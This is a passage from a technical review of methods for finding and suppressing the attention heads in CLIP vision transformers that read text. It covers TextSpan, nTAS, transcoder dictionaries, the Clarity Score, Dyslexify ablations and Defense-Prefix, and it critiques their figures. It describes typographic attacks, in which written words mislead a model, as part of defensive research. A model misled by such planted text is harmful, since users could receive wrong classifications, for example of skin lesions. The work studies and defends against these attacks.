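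*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) later encountered a similar ambiguity in the language decoder of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the part of the model that writes the answer. Instead of captions, it used the vectors that the decoder associates with each word it can output. The researchers kept only the words for a chosen topic and scored each head by the share of its variance that these words could explain. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) devotes a chapter to the method and relates it to TextSpan.

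The 16 heads that scored highest on MNIST overlapped substantially with the 16 for SVHN. Reversing the sign of either set's outputs also clearly lowered accuracy on German traffic signs, many of which carry numbers. So some heads matter for numbers in handwriting, on houses and on road signs. The experiment doesn't show whether these heads are needed to recognise the digits or to produce the right number in the answer. It also didn't test letters or words.

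### The phrase list limits what can be found

TextSpan can only choose from the phrases it is given. After seeing the first results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more examples of the patterns they had noticed, including more letters. This was a sensible way to describe the heads more precisely, but it also made TextSpan more likely to pick five phrases about letters in a row. If the pool had contained only one or two letters, other phrases would have filled the same head's remaining places, and the head would have looked less specialised.

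The letter phrases describe single characters, but typographic attacks use whole words. A written word and the thing it names can have similar vectors in CLIP, so a head whose output varied with words like "goose" and "iPod" might be labeled "Animals" or "Objects". TextSpan would then put a reading head among the heads for ordinary objects. One could test this by running TextSpan on pictures of words on a blank background, where no objects could explain the variation.

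Gandelsman and colleagues give three possible reasons why a head has no clear label: the phrase that would describe it is missing, it has no coherent role, or it has one only in combination with other heads.

### Heads that act through later layers

Direct contribution also misses any effect that a head has by changing the input to later layers. In the cat example, suppose that an early head E adds a signal to the class token that has no direct effect on the choice between "goose" and "cat", so its direct score is 0. Head A, several layers later, uses this signal to find the word. Without this signal, head A's term shrinks from (3, 1) to (1, 1), its difference falls from +0.4 to 0, and the total changes from +0.1 to −0.3. Switching off head E would therefore correct CLIP's answer. Head E's total effect is this change in the total, measured by running the later layers again without the head,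 and here all of it is indirect.

The same problem arises when reading takes several steps. If one head combines neighbouring letters at a patch and a later head copies the result to the class token, measuring direct contribution identifies only the later head, even though the earlier one may have recognised the word.

This may well matter in ViT-B. Head 5 in layer 6 had the highest attention score in Hufe and colleagues' search, but a TextSpan analysis limited to the last four layers would miss it. Probe accuracy for the word rises mainly after the layers with such heads, which fits an indirect role better than the possibility that the head attends to text with little effect.

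Balasubramanian and colleagues note that their decomposition could in principle be extended to the contribution one component makes through another. ViT-B has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and longer chains would add more. Even with this extension, the method would follow content only through the linear parts of the network, not through the softmax that sets the attention weights. It would therefore miss head E, which affects the answer by changing where head A attends. To measure that effect, researchers have to switch off head E inside the model and let the later layers recompute.

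## Can a typographic head be found by the features inside its output?

Unlike TextSpan, two methods by Liu and colleagues at the University of Virginia need no list of phrases. They treat a head's output as a mixture of features, each a direction in the space of vectors the head can produce. They then determine whether each feature depends more on the image patches that contain text or on the other patches. A head whose features depend mostly on the text patches is a candidate typographic head, even if no phrase describes its output.

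Liu and colleagues used randomly drawn directions as features in their paper at the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), then trained a dictionary of features in their November 2026 paper. They used the same formula in both papers to trace a feature back to the patches.

### Which patches drive a feature

Take one head and one image. As before, $A_j$ is the attention weight from the class token to token $j$, and $v_j$ is the value vector that the head can copy from that token. If $u$ is the direction of a feature, token $j$ has the feature value $V_j = \langle v_j, u\rangle$. The strength of the feature in the head's output is then the weighted average

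$$F = \sum_j A_j V_j$$

How much would $F$ change if the head attended slightly more to token $j$? The weights come from the scores $s_j$ (also called attention logits) through a softmax, so raising one score raises that token's weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial s_j} = A_k(\delta_{jk} - A_j)$$

Here $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $V_k$ and summing over all tokens gives

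$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j V_j - A_j \sum_k A_k V_k = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

A token's attribution is therefore its attention weight times the amount by which its feature value exceeds the average. The average is subtracted because extra attention to one token reduces attention to the rest. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the same identity for training language models, where it explains why attention moves towards tokens whose values reduce the error more than average.

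Suppose that a head attends to the class token, one text patch and two object patches:

| Token | Attention weight | Feature value | Value minus average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.4 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.32 |
| Text patch | 0.3 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Object patch 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Object patch 2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.08 |

The average is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Raising the text patch's score by 0.1 would strengthen the feature by about 0.036, while raising the second object patch's score by the same amount would weaken it slightly.

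### From attributions to nTAS

The normalised text attribution, nTAS, turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. It sets negative attributions to zero, then averages the rest separately over the patches with text and the patches without. The class token belongs to neither group. If the averages are $a_{\text{text}}$ and $a_{\text{other}}$,

$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{a_{\text{text}}}{a_{\text{text}} + a_{\text{other}}}$$

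In the example, $a_{\text{text}}$ is 0.36 and $a_{\text{other}}$ is (0.04 + 0)/2 = 0.02, so nTAS is 0.36/0.38, or about 0.95. The attention score for the same head and image is only 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, because it doesn't account for how much of the feature each patch carries.

Averaging per patch also avoids a problem with the attention score, whose baseline depends on how much of the image the text covers. An nTAS of 0.5 means the average text patch and the average non-text patch support the feature equally, whatever the size of the text.

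Both papers compute nTAS on photographs with a strip of text along one randomly chosen edge. In the ECCV paper, the words also vary in colour and font.

This partly answers the objection that attention weights alone don't show what a head passes on. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) raised that objection early, for language models, and proposed measuring the length of the vector that a head copies from each token after weighting it by attention. But nTAS is a ratio that only compares patches within one head, so it would stay the same if every value vector in that head shrank to a tenth of its length.

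Nearly idle heads remain a problem for the same reason. The head in the earlier example, with 98% of its weight on the class token, 1.2% on text and 0.8% on another patch, has an nTAS of about 0.75 if the feature values are 0, 2 and 1 respectively.

Using a gradient also means that a head that relies more on text can get a lower score. Suppose that a head puts 98% of its weight on a text patch with a feature value of 2, and 1% on each of two object patches with values of 3 and 0. The text supplies more than 98% of the feature's strength. But the text patch's value barely exceeds the weighted average of 1.99, so the patch gets an attribution of 0.0098, while the first object patch gets 0.0101. The head's nTAS is 0.66, well below the 0.95 of the earlier head, which relied on text less.

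Once a softmax weight is close to 1, a small change in its score has almost no effect, which researchers call saturation. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) studied saturation in language models and found that gradient estimates missed many components with a large real effect, especially among the queries and keys that determine attention. Recomputing the softmax exactly recovered many of them. nTAS has no such correction, so it may underestimate the heads that attend most strongly to a word.

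### Drawing directions at random

The formula requires a direction $u$. The ECCV method draws many directions at random and relies on some lining up with a real feature by chance. Liu and colleagues call this a "stochastic lottery".

The idea that a random direction might mean something appeared earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). It compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random combinations of units, and both sets looked equally coherent. *Network Dissection* (2017) tested this numerically by randomly rotating a layer's axes and counting how many visual concepts its units still matched. The number fell, so random directions are not as good as a trained network's own units, at least by that measure.

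Liu and colleagues argue that random directions can work well enough inside a single head. They write each patch's value vector as

$$v_j = \alpha_j c + \xi_j$$

where $c$ is the direction of the feature they want (say, the presence of letters), $\alpha_j$ is how much of it patch $j$ carries, and $\xi_j$ is everything else the patch carries, which they call interference. A random direction $u$ picks up some of both. It counts as a hit if the wanted signal at the weakest text patch is larger than the interference at any patch, by a margin $\tau$.

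They draw each entry of $u$ from a normal distribution with variance $1/d_{\text{head}}$. The interference at a patch then also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\|\xi_j\|/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. With $N$ patches, the largest interference stays below $\|\xi_{\max}\|\sqrt{4\ln N/d_{\text{head}}}$ with probability at least $1 - 2/N$, or 99% for 196 patches. The signal has standard deviation $\alpha/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $\alpha$ is the amount of the feature at the weakest text patch. A direction is therefore a hit if a standard normal variable exceeds

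$$z = \frac{\|\xi_{\max}\|\sqrt{4\ln N} + \tau\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}{\alpha}$$

If this happens with probability $p$, the number of draws $K$ needed to get at least one hit with probability $P$ is

$$K \geq \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Everything depends on how strong the interference is relative to the signal. Take 196 patches and no extra margin. If the interference is half as strong as the signal, $z$ is 2.3 and about 1.1% of directions are hits, so 280 draws give a 95% chance of at least one. If the two are equally strong, $z$ is 4.6, about two directions in a million are hits, and the same chance takes around 1.4 million draws. (Liu and colleagues approximate $p$ by $e^{-z^2/2}$, which is more optimistic: it gives 7% in the first case.)

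The main benefit of a head's low dimension comes through $\|\xi_{\max}\|$. The residual stream carries the features of every head at once, while a head's value matrix lets through only some of them, so fewer features interfere with a text feature. The dimension itself matters less than one might expect. Without the margin $\tau$, $d_{\text{head}}$ drops out of the formula, because the signal and the interference shrink together as the dimension grows. The argument is plausible, but it leaves open how strong the interference is in a real head. The search is trivial if the interference is half as strong as the signal, but hopeless if it is equally strong.

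### A score that averages hits and misses

Liu and colleagues drew 16 directions for each dimension of a head's output, or 1,024 for a head with 64 dimensions. They ran 1,280 images through the model, each with text at one edge, and scored each head by its mean nTAS across all its directions and images. The procedure took 7.5 seconds for ViT-B and 46 seconds for ViT-bigG on one A100 GPU.

The lottery argument gives little support for taking the mean, because it shows only that at least one direction is likely to be a hit. Among 1,024 directions, a single hit moves the mean by less than 0.001. If the ranking works, typical directions must be informative too.

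The formula suggests why they would be. For a random $u$, the attribution $A_j\langle v_j - o, u\rangle$, where $o$ is the head's whole output, follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The expected value of its positive part is proportional to its standard deviation, so averaging over many random directions gives each patch a positive attribution proportional to

$$A_j\,\|v_j - o\|$$

This is the patch's attention weight times the distance between its value vector and the head's output. The head's mean score therefore depends largely on how much its text patches stand out, regardless of direction. One could compute this quantity without sampling any directions, and it resembles the measure in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. It doesn't match the mean nTAS exactly, because nTAS takes a ratio for each direction before averaging.

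That ratio could give a middling score to a head that copies the same "there is text here" signal from every letter, because a random direction is as likely to be $-u$ as $u$. Reversing the direction in the worked example changes the sign of every attribution, so the text patch drops to zero, only the second object patch has a positive value, and nTAS falls from 0.95 to 0. The average over the two directions is about 0.47. If the text patches carry different values, as they might for different letters, some of them have positive values in each direction and the score stays high. The method may therefore favour heads that pass on varied information about the text over those that only signal its presence.

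Liu and colleagues tested whether the scores were repeatable by varying the number of directions from 4 to 64 per dimension and repeating the draw with four random seeds. From about 8 per dimension, or 512 for a 64-dimensional head, the scores hardly differed between seeds. Averaging alone would produce this stability, since the mean of 512 independent numbers between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.022. The stability is therefore little evidence that any of the directions corresponds to a real feature.

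Some directions in a head's output seem to line up with text. In one of the paper's illustrations, a direction with an nTAS of 0.90 produces attribution maps that concentrate on the lettering in several photographs, while a direction that doesn't line up with text produces a diffuse map. These are selected examples, and the head's score also includes the many directions whose maps are diffuse.

### A dictionary with a separate encoder for each head

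The November paper replaces random directions with learned ones. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's internal activity. The encoder turns an activity vector into a long list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are nonzero for any one input. The decoder rebuilds the vector from those few. Researchers hope each latent will stand for one recognisable feature. A transcoder has the same structure but predicts a later stage of the computation instead of rebuilding its input.

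Liu and colleagues train one transcoder per layer. Its input is the set of head outputs $x_1, \dots, x_h$ before the output projection, and its target is what the whole attention block adds to the residual stream, $o = W_O x$. (From here on, $o$ means this block output.) Each head has its own encoder matrix $W_i$, but all heads share a decoder:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{Concat}(W_1 x_1, \dots, W_h x_h) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

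TopK keeps the 128 largest latents and sets the others to zero. A layer of ViT-B has 12 × 1,024 = 12,288 latents, 16 for each dimension of each head, so about 1% are active at a time. Training leaves CLIP unchanged and minimises the squared error $\|o - \hat{o}\|^2$ on ImageNet's training images, without their class labels. It runs for 30 epochs, each using a random tenth of the images.

The separate encoders are the main difference from earlier work. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a single dictionary on the joined outputs of all the heads in a layer of a language model, because several heads may represent a feature together and a dictionary for one head would capture only that head's part. To connect a latent to particular heads, they split its decoder vector into one slice per head and compared the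 lengths of the slices.

Liu and colleagues make the opposite choice because they want to score heads. If one head detects the shape of a cat and another detects the letters "cat", an undivided dictionary might merge the two into one latent that responds to both cats and the printed word. It would then be unclear which head's score the latent should count toward. With separate encoders, every latent belongs to exactly one head. However, a feature spread over several heads is split across several latents, and the dictionary reproduces the block's output somewhat less accurately than an undivided one of the same size.

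Each latent then gets an nTAS, computed with its encoder vector in place of the random $u$. A head's score is the mean over its latents. Learned directions have the advantage of a definite sign, because training determines which end of the direction counts as "active". A text latent therefore has no mirror image that cancels half its score.

Good scores on standard tests don't establish that a sparse autoencoder's latents are the features a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on language models, along with versions in which they froze part of the autoencoder at random values or kept it close to them. The restricted versions did about as well as the ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the latents were and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

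Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and checked how many each design recovered. The TopK design, which the November paper uses, recovered 43%, mainly the most common ones, while the other three designs recovered 7–9%. Text is common in photographs, so a dictionary may well find a general text feature, but it could easily miss rarer ones, such as a feature for a particular word or script.

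These results also make the ECCV paper's random directions look like a reasonable shortcut, since learning the directions seems to add little by the usual measures. The comparison is loose, however, because the restricted autoencoders still trained the rest of the network, while the ECCV method trains nothing.

### The Clarity Score

The dictionary makes a second score possible, one that doesn't require any added text. For each latent, take the $N$ images that activate it most strongly and measure how similar they are to one another. The Clarity Score of latent $c$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of these images:

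$$\text{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i} \text{sim}(e_i, e_j)$$

where $e_i$ is CLIP's image vector for the $i$-th image. A latent for mallards might have three top images with pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75, which gives a score of 0.75. A latent for lettering might respond most to a bottle, a book cover and a shopfront, with similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.25 and so a score of 0.25.

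Text latents therefore tend to have low Clarity Scores. The images that activate them share little besides lettering, and CLIP's image vectors mostly reflect what a picture shows. Liu and colleagues display two latents in ViT-B that respond to product labels, book covers, watermarks and engraved plaques. Both have an nTAS of 0.92, and their Clarity Scores are 0.23 and 0.27. Two latents for objects in the same layer have nTAS values of 0.07 and 0.08 and Clarity Scores of 0.70 and 0.72. The researchers picked these examples from the extremes, so they don't show how cleanly the scores separate the latents in between.

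*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduced the score for a different purpose, to estimate how easily a person could see what a component responds to. The paper notes that the score can also be low for reasons unrelated to text, either because the images contain a lot of distracting background or because the concept is so abstract that its examples look unrelated.

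Low scores are also common. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the final class token of ViT-L and examined 17,455 latents that were active on at least 20 images. Most had low clarity. Clarity correlated strongly (0.75) with how intensely a latent responded to its top images, so many of the unclear latents were probably just weak. A head full of weak latents could therefore have a low average score without reading text. A low Clarity Score is a reason to suspect a head, but confirming the suspicion requires nTAS or an ablation.

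The score can also make the opposite error, because it relies on CLIP to judge similarity, and CLIP can read. If a latent responds to one particular word, its top images may all show that word, and CLIP will place them close together for the same reason that typographic attacks work. The latent then looks as clear as one for mallards. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by overlaying a small set of words on the scoring images. They could avoid the error by comparing the same top images with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. The error is less likely with ordinary photographs, which contain a wide variety of words.

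For the main results, they computed the score on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Far fewer would be enough, because the rankings of heads from different random samples of 1,000 images had a correlation of at least 0.90 with one another. For samples of 5,000 images, the correlation was 0.98.

### Where to draw the line

Neither score has a natural cut-off, so both papers compare each head with the others in its layer. If $H_L$ is the set of head scores in layer $L$, the threshold is

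$$\text{mean}(H_L) + \beta \cdot \text{std}(H_L)$$

For nTAS, heads above the threshold count as typographic, and for the Clarity Score, heads below it do.

| Method | Threshold | Labelled images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, nTAS | $\beta = 1$ by default, or tuned | None at the default |
| Dictionary, nTAS | $\beta > 0$, tuned | A small synthetic attack set |
| Dictionary, Clarity Score | $\beta = -1$, fixed | None |

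A rule of this kind nearly always selects some heads. In ViT-H, the ECCV method considers 96 heads and selects 24 of them at $\beta = 0.5$, 15 at $\beta = 1$ and 4 at $\beta = 2$. Normally distributed scores would give about 30, 15 and 2, so the number of selected heads doesn't show that typographic heads form a distinct group. The default $\beta$ doesn't need to be exact, since suppressing the 24 heads or the 15 protected the model about equally well, but suppressing only the 4 heads selected at $\beta = 2$ gave less protection.

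Comparing heads only within a layer can also miss high-scoring heads and select unremarkable ones. If six heads in a layer score 0.9 and six score 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the high-scoring heads sit exactly one standard deviation above the mean and none exceeds the threshold. If eleven heads score 0.50 and one scores 0.55, that one is more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the rule selects it even though its score is only slightly higher than the others. This may matter in practice for ViT-H, where Liu and colleagues noticed a "dark zone" from layer 22 to layer 26, whereas the text-focused heads in ViT-B are spread more evenly.

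Both papers also select heads only from the last 20% of layers (the last two in ViT-B and the last six in ViT-H). One reason, according to the November paper, is that the heads in these layers produce increasingly different outputs, each closer to the final image vector. Some of this closeness is inevitable, as the paper notes, because the final vector is a sum that includes those outputs. Like the TextSpan analysis of the last four layers, this restriction excludes mid-network heads such as head 5 in layer 6 of ViT-B.

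Only the Clarity Score fully fits the description "label-free" in the November paper's title. It uses unlabelled photographs to train the dictionary and score the heads, and its threshold is fixed in advance. The nTAS scores also need no class labels, only the position of the added text. But Liu and colleagues choose the nTAS threshold on a synthetic attack set made from a 0.1% sample of ImageNet-100, and finding the threshold that best protects the model requires knowing which object each picture shows. This is far less labelled data than the full ImageNet-100 training set on which Hufe and colleagues tested their heads, but the attack set also provides information about what kind of failure to look for, which the Clarity Score does not have.

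## What happens when the high-scoring heads are switched off?

Researchers suppress the high-scoring heads while CLIP is running to test whether its answers depend on them. If those heads carry information about the written word, CLIP should then name the pictured object more often under attack, and its answers on ordinary images should change little.

### Two ways to suppress a head

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues introduced two interventions in *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025), an early version of *Dyslexify*. The simpler one, zeroing, replaces whatever the head adds to the class token with zeros. The other leaves the head running but moves its attention from the patches to the class token. A dial $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the class token's share, and the patches divide the rest in their old proportions:

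$$a_0' = \alpha, \qquad a_j' = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k}$$

For a head that normally puts 40% of its attention on the class token, the weights might change like this:

| Setting | Class token | Text patches | Object patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| $\alpha = 0.7$ | 0.70 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\alpha = 1$ the head copies nothing from the patches, but it still passes on the class token's value vector, here at 2.5 times the usual weight. This may disturb the model less than zeroing the head, because the heads that Hufe and colleagues selected already attend heavily to the class token when a picture contains no text. Lower values of $\alpha$ weaken the contributions of text and object patches alike, so they can't filter out only the text.

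Both interventions change only what the head adds to the class token. The head still writes to the patch tokens, so information about the word can reach the class token through other heads. It can also reach models such as LLaVA, which take patch tokens as input.

Hufe and colleagues turned the dial in steps of 0.1 on ImageNet-100-typo, for all the selected heads at once. Raising $\alpha$ made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. The second result is the more informative one. Damage to a network could easily impair reading by accident, but it is harder to see why forcing these particular heads to look at the patches would strengthen the attack unless they copy the word. (One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of $\alpha$. The definition here follows the equation, and a later sweep by Liu and colleagues agrees with it: object accuracy under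 attack was highest at $\alpha = 1$, while clean accuracy barely changed.)

### How Dyslexify chooses its heads

Dyslexify builds its set of heads greedily, starting from the attention score:

1. Rank all heads by attention score.
2. Zero the highest-ranked head not yet tried, together with the heads already selected.
3. Measure object accuracy on clean images and on attacked images.
4. Keep the head in the set if accuracy under attack rises and clean accuracy stays within 1 point of the unmodified model's. Otherwise restore the head and count a skip.
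5. Stop after ten skips.

This kind of search can miss heads that duplicate each other. If two heads each bring in the word and either one is enough to mislead the model, removing just one changes nothing, so the search misses both.

The final sets range from 8 of 144 heads (5.6%) in ViT-B to 29 of 288 (10.1%) in ViT-L. The ViT-L total seems to be wrong, because it corresponds to 12 heads per layer instead of 16. With the standard total of 384, the share is 7.6%. The total for ViT-H has the same problem.

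The early version of the method chose heads without using attacked images. It removed heads in order of attention score until clean accuracy had fallen by a point. That rule selected 13 heads in ViT-L instead of 29, and 59 in ViT-bigG instead of 26, so the size of the set depends heavily on the search procedure and should not be read as a count of the typographic heads in each model.

### Printed words and handwritten notes

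The table gives the change in object accuracy, in points, that Hufe and colleagues measured with the final sets:

| Model | Heads zeroed | ImageNet-100-typo | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | +19.9 | +12.0 | +31.1 | +14.5 | +0.6 |
| ViT-L | 29 | +20.3 | +16.6 | +10.0 | +14.5 | −0.2 |
| ViT-H | 24 | +21.3 | +15.2 | +26.7 | +21.8 | −0.3 |
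| ViT-G | 29 | +22.1 | +12.0 | +9.4 | +16.4 | −0.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | +16.7 | +11.9 | +20.0 | +21.8 | −0.3 |

On the synthetic images, zeroing the heads recovers about 72% of the accuracy lost to the overlaid words, or 60% in ViT-G. That is a large effect for a few dozen heads. But the search used the correct labels to select heads whose removal helped on images of this kind, so some of the gain comes from how the heads were selected.

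The photographs of notes are a better test because they weren't used to select the heads. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) describes RTA-100 as 1,000 photographs, taken from 10 cm to 2 m away, of objects with wrong names written on coloured tags stuck to them, although Liu and colleagues describe the set as partly synthetic. The average gain on RTA-100 is 13.5 points, against 20.1 on the synthetic images. The heads chosen on printed overlays therefore matter for notes too, and the lower figure is the fairer estimate of what the method achieves.

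Gains on synthetic attacks can be misleading, because a method that trains on rendered text can partly learn what rendered text looks like. Azuma and Matsui compared their method on a ViT-B/32 with PAINT, a fine-tuning method from the same paper as the PAINT photographs. On synthetic attacks, PAINT raised average accuracy from 34.6% to 49.9%, while their method raised it to 44.2%. On photographs, their method did better, raising accuracy from 46.8% to 64.5%, while PAINT reached 55.0%.

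The early version of Dyslexify searched for heads without attacked images and still achieved average gains of 16.9 points on ImageNet-100-typo and 9.5 on RTA-100. Both gains were larger in the final version, so choosing heads on printed overlays also seems to have helped with the notes in RTA-100. However, the RTA-100 baselines differ by up to 3 points between versions.

Switching off the heads slightly reduces accuracy on clean images, though sometimes by more than 1 point. The tolerance for lost accuracy applies only to ImageNet-100, and ViT-L lost 1.2 points on Food-101, a dataset of dishes, and 1.7 on a dataset of aircraft models.

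### Changing the captions instead

Azuma and Matsui's method, Defense-Prefix, leaves the image encoder alone. It learns a single word vector, written [DP], and places it before the class name, so that the caption becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". Training minimises

$$L = -\log p_{\text{DP}}(y \mid I_{\text{attacked}}) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid I)\,\|\,p_{\text{DP}}(\cdot \mid I)\big)$$

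Here $y$ is the pictured object, $p$ gives the class probabilities with ordinary captions, and $p_{\text{DP}}$ gives them with the prefix. The first term rewards the right answer on an attacked image. The second term, with $\lambda = 3$, keeps the answers on the original image close to what they were without the prefix. Average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets was 61.6% for unmodified CLIP, 60.9% with the full method and 55.4% without the second term.

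The prefix changes only the caption vectors, so the image vector still contains whatever the heads copied from the text. A method can therefore improve accuracy under attack without finding the source of the problem. The more specific evidence for typographic heads is that suppressing a small set of them inside the encoder is enough to restore many answers while leaving ordinary classification nearly intact.

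Hufe and colleagues trained a prefix for ViT-L and compared it with Dyslexify. Dyslexify gained more on RTA-100 (16.6 points against 7.8) and PAINT (14.5 against 10.0), but the prefix gained more on Disentangling (32.2 against 10.0). With 180 photographs, that last gap is too large to be chance. The prefix also raised clean ImageNet-100 accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered accuracy on aircraft by 3.4. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the prefix learned something about the ImageNet-100 classes it was trained on, which seems likely.

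### Blurring the text

A much simpler defence is to find the text and blur it. Hufe and colleagues ran the text detector PaddleOCR on ImageNet-100-typo and applied a strong Gaussian blur to every box it returned. This beat Dyslexify on all five models, by 2 to 5 points on four of them and by 11 on ViT-G. On clean images, accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original.

They reply that blurring adds work for every image, whereas Dyslexify modifies the model once and adds no computation when the model runs. The search took about an hour for ViT-B and nearly seven for ViT-H on one H200 GPU. They also point out that blurring reveals nothing about how the model reads, which is right and is the better reason to care about the method. How much the extra work matters depends on the application, since many could accommodate a text detector.

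In ViT-G, blurring the text raised accuracy to 79.6%, while Dyslexify raised it only to 68.8%. This suggests that much of the accuracy Dyslexify failed to recover was lost because the model still read the word, not because the word covered part of the object. Combining the two methods did no better than blurring alone, except for a negligible gain of 0.02 points in ViT-H. The comparison covers only printed overlays, which are easy for a text detector to find, and handwriting on a crumpled note could be harder to detect.

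### Skin lesions

Hufe and colleagues also tried the method on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L adapted to classify photographs of skin lesions. Here a misleading word could make the model report a malignant lesion as benign. They repeated the search on ISIC2019, a collection of lesion images, and a copy with class names written on the pictures, then tested the result on four datasets:

| Dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
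|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 84.4% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 32.5% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 40.2% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

The protection is nearly complete on Melanoma but weak on HAM10k, where the ablation recovered 5 of the 16 points lost to the attack. The datasets also overlap, because ISIC2019 includes images from the BCN20k and HAM10k collections, and all the attacks are synthetic. The experiment shows that the vulnerability persists after specialised medical training and that the same kind of search can reduce it, but a hospital would need stronger evidence before relying on the result.

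### Heads chosen by their features

Liu and colleagues suppressed the heads they had selected with their own scores, using $\alpha = 1$. RTA-100 is the fairest set for comparing methods because it is the largest collection of photographed notes and every row uses all 1,000 images. The last column gives the average change on clean ImageNet-100, in points.

| Method | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-G | ViT-bigG | Average | Clean |
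|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 56.4% | 54.6% | 53.4% | 50.2% | 60.9% | 55.1% | 0 |
| Defense-Prefix | 65.6% | 62.9% | 63.5% | 58.1% | 67.8% | 63.6% | −0.1 |
| Dyslexify, original results | 68.3% | 71.0% | 68.3% | 62.0% | 72.9% | 68.5% | −0.5 |
| Random directions, nTAS | 68.7% | 68.9% | 76.2% | 68.8% | 75.7% | 71.7% | −0.5 |
| Dictionary, nTAS | 68.7% | 67.7% | 75.6% | 66.0% | 75.8% | 70.8% | −0.4 |
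| Dictionary, Clarity Score | 66.1% | 66.2% | 75.2% | 67.2% | 74.7% | 69.9% | −1.0 |

All three feature-based methods beat Dyslexify on average, entirely because of their results on the three larger models. Dyslexify does best on ViT-L. The learned dictionaries did no better than random directions. The 95% confidence intervals on the gains for individual models extend 2 to 3 points either way, so the three feature-based methods are hard to tell apart here.

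A few heads can account for much of the effect. In ViT-H, Liu and colleagues reached 66.5% on RTA-100 by suppressing only four heads, with no loss on clean images. Suppressing 15 heads gave 76.3%, so suppressing four was enough for more than half of that gain.

The ECCV paper also reports that switching off the heads in ViT-H reduced how often the model chose the written word on RTA-100 from 42.0% to 14.4%, while object accuracy rose from 53.4% to 76.2%. The share of images on which the model chose some third label roughly doubled, from 4.6% to 9.4%. So suppression is better at stopping the model from answering with the word than at restoring the right answer.

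Liu and colleagues' two reruns of Dyslexify also differ from each other. On RTA-100 with ViT-G, Hufe and colleagues reported 62.0%, the ECCV rerun gave 67.0%, and the November rerun gave 59.9%. The 7-point spread is larger than the average lead of any of the newer methods. Hufe and colleagues say that a small random subset of images yields nearly identical sets of heads, which is hard to reconcile with these reruns, although the reruns may differ in other ways.

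The November paper's percentages for the Disentangling photographs fit a set of 160 images for its own methods, but 180 for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify. Twenty objects and eight attack words make 160 combinations, so the other 20 photographs probably carry no misleading word. The baseline results support this, since the unmodified models seem to have classified 19 or 20 of those 20 correctly. If so, the larger set raises the older methods' scores, and the Clarity Score's lead over Defense-Prefix is larger than the reported averages of 82.4% and 67.8% suggest. The two groups of results for PAINT also fit different numbers of images, 110 and 103.

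The Clarity Score's weakest result is on ViT-bigG, where switching off the heads it selected lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points, from 85.4% to 82.1%. Switching off the heads selected by nTAS lowered it by only 0.7 points. Since low clarity can have causes other than text, the heads selected by the Clarity Score probably include some that object recognition depends on.

The results were similar on a second test set. Liu and colleagues used an image-editing model to add words to 5,000 ImageNet-100 pictures in seven styles, including neon signs, billboards and engraved plates. On these pictures, switching off the heads selected by Clarity Score raised ViT-bigG's accuracy by 12.8 points, and switching off those selected by nTAS raised it by 18.0. Both selections did better than chance, since switching off random sets of the same size lowered the model's accuracy on average.

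### Suppressing a head only when it is active

Most pictures contain no misleading text, so suppressing the heads on every image incurs a cost that is often unnecessary. In the November paper, Liu and colleagues therefore added a gate. For each selected head $i$ they measure the length of the vector that it adds to the class token:

$$\varphi_i(x) = \Big\| \Big(\sum_j A_j v_j\Big) W_O \Big\|$$

They first run clean images through the model to find the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of this length. At test time they suppress the head only if

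$$\frac{\varphi_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

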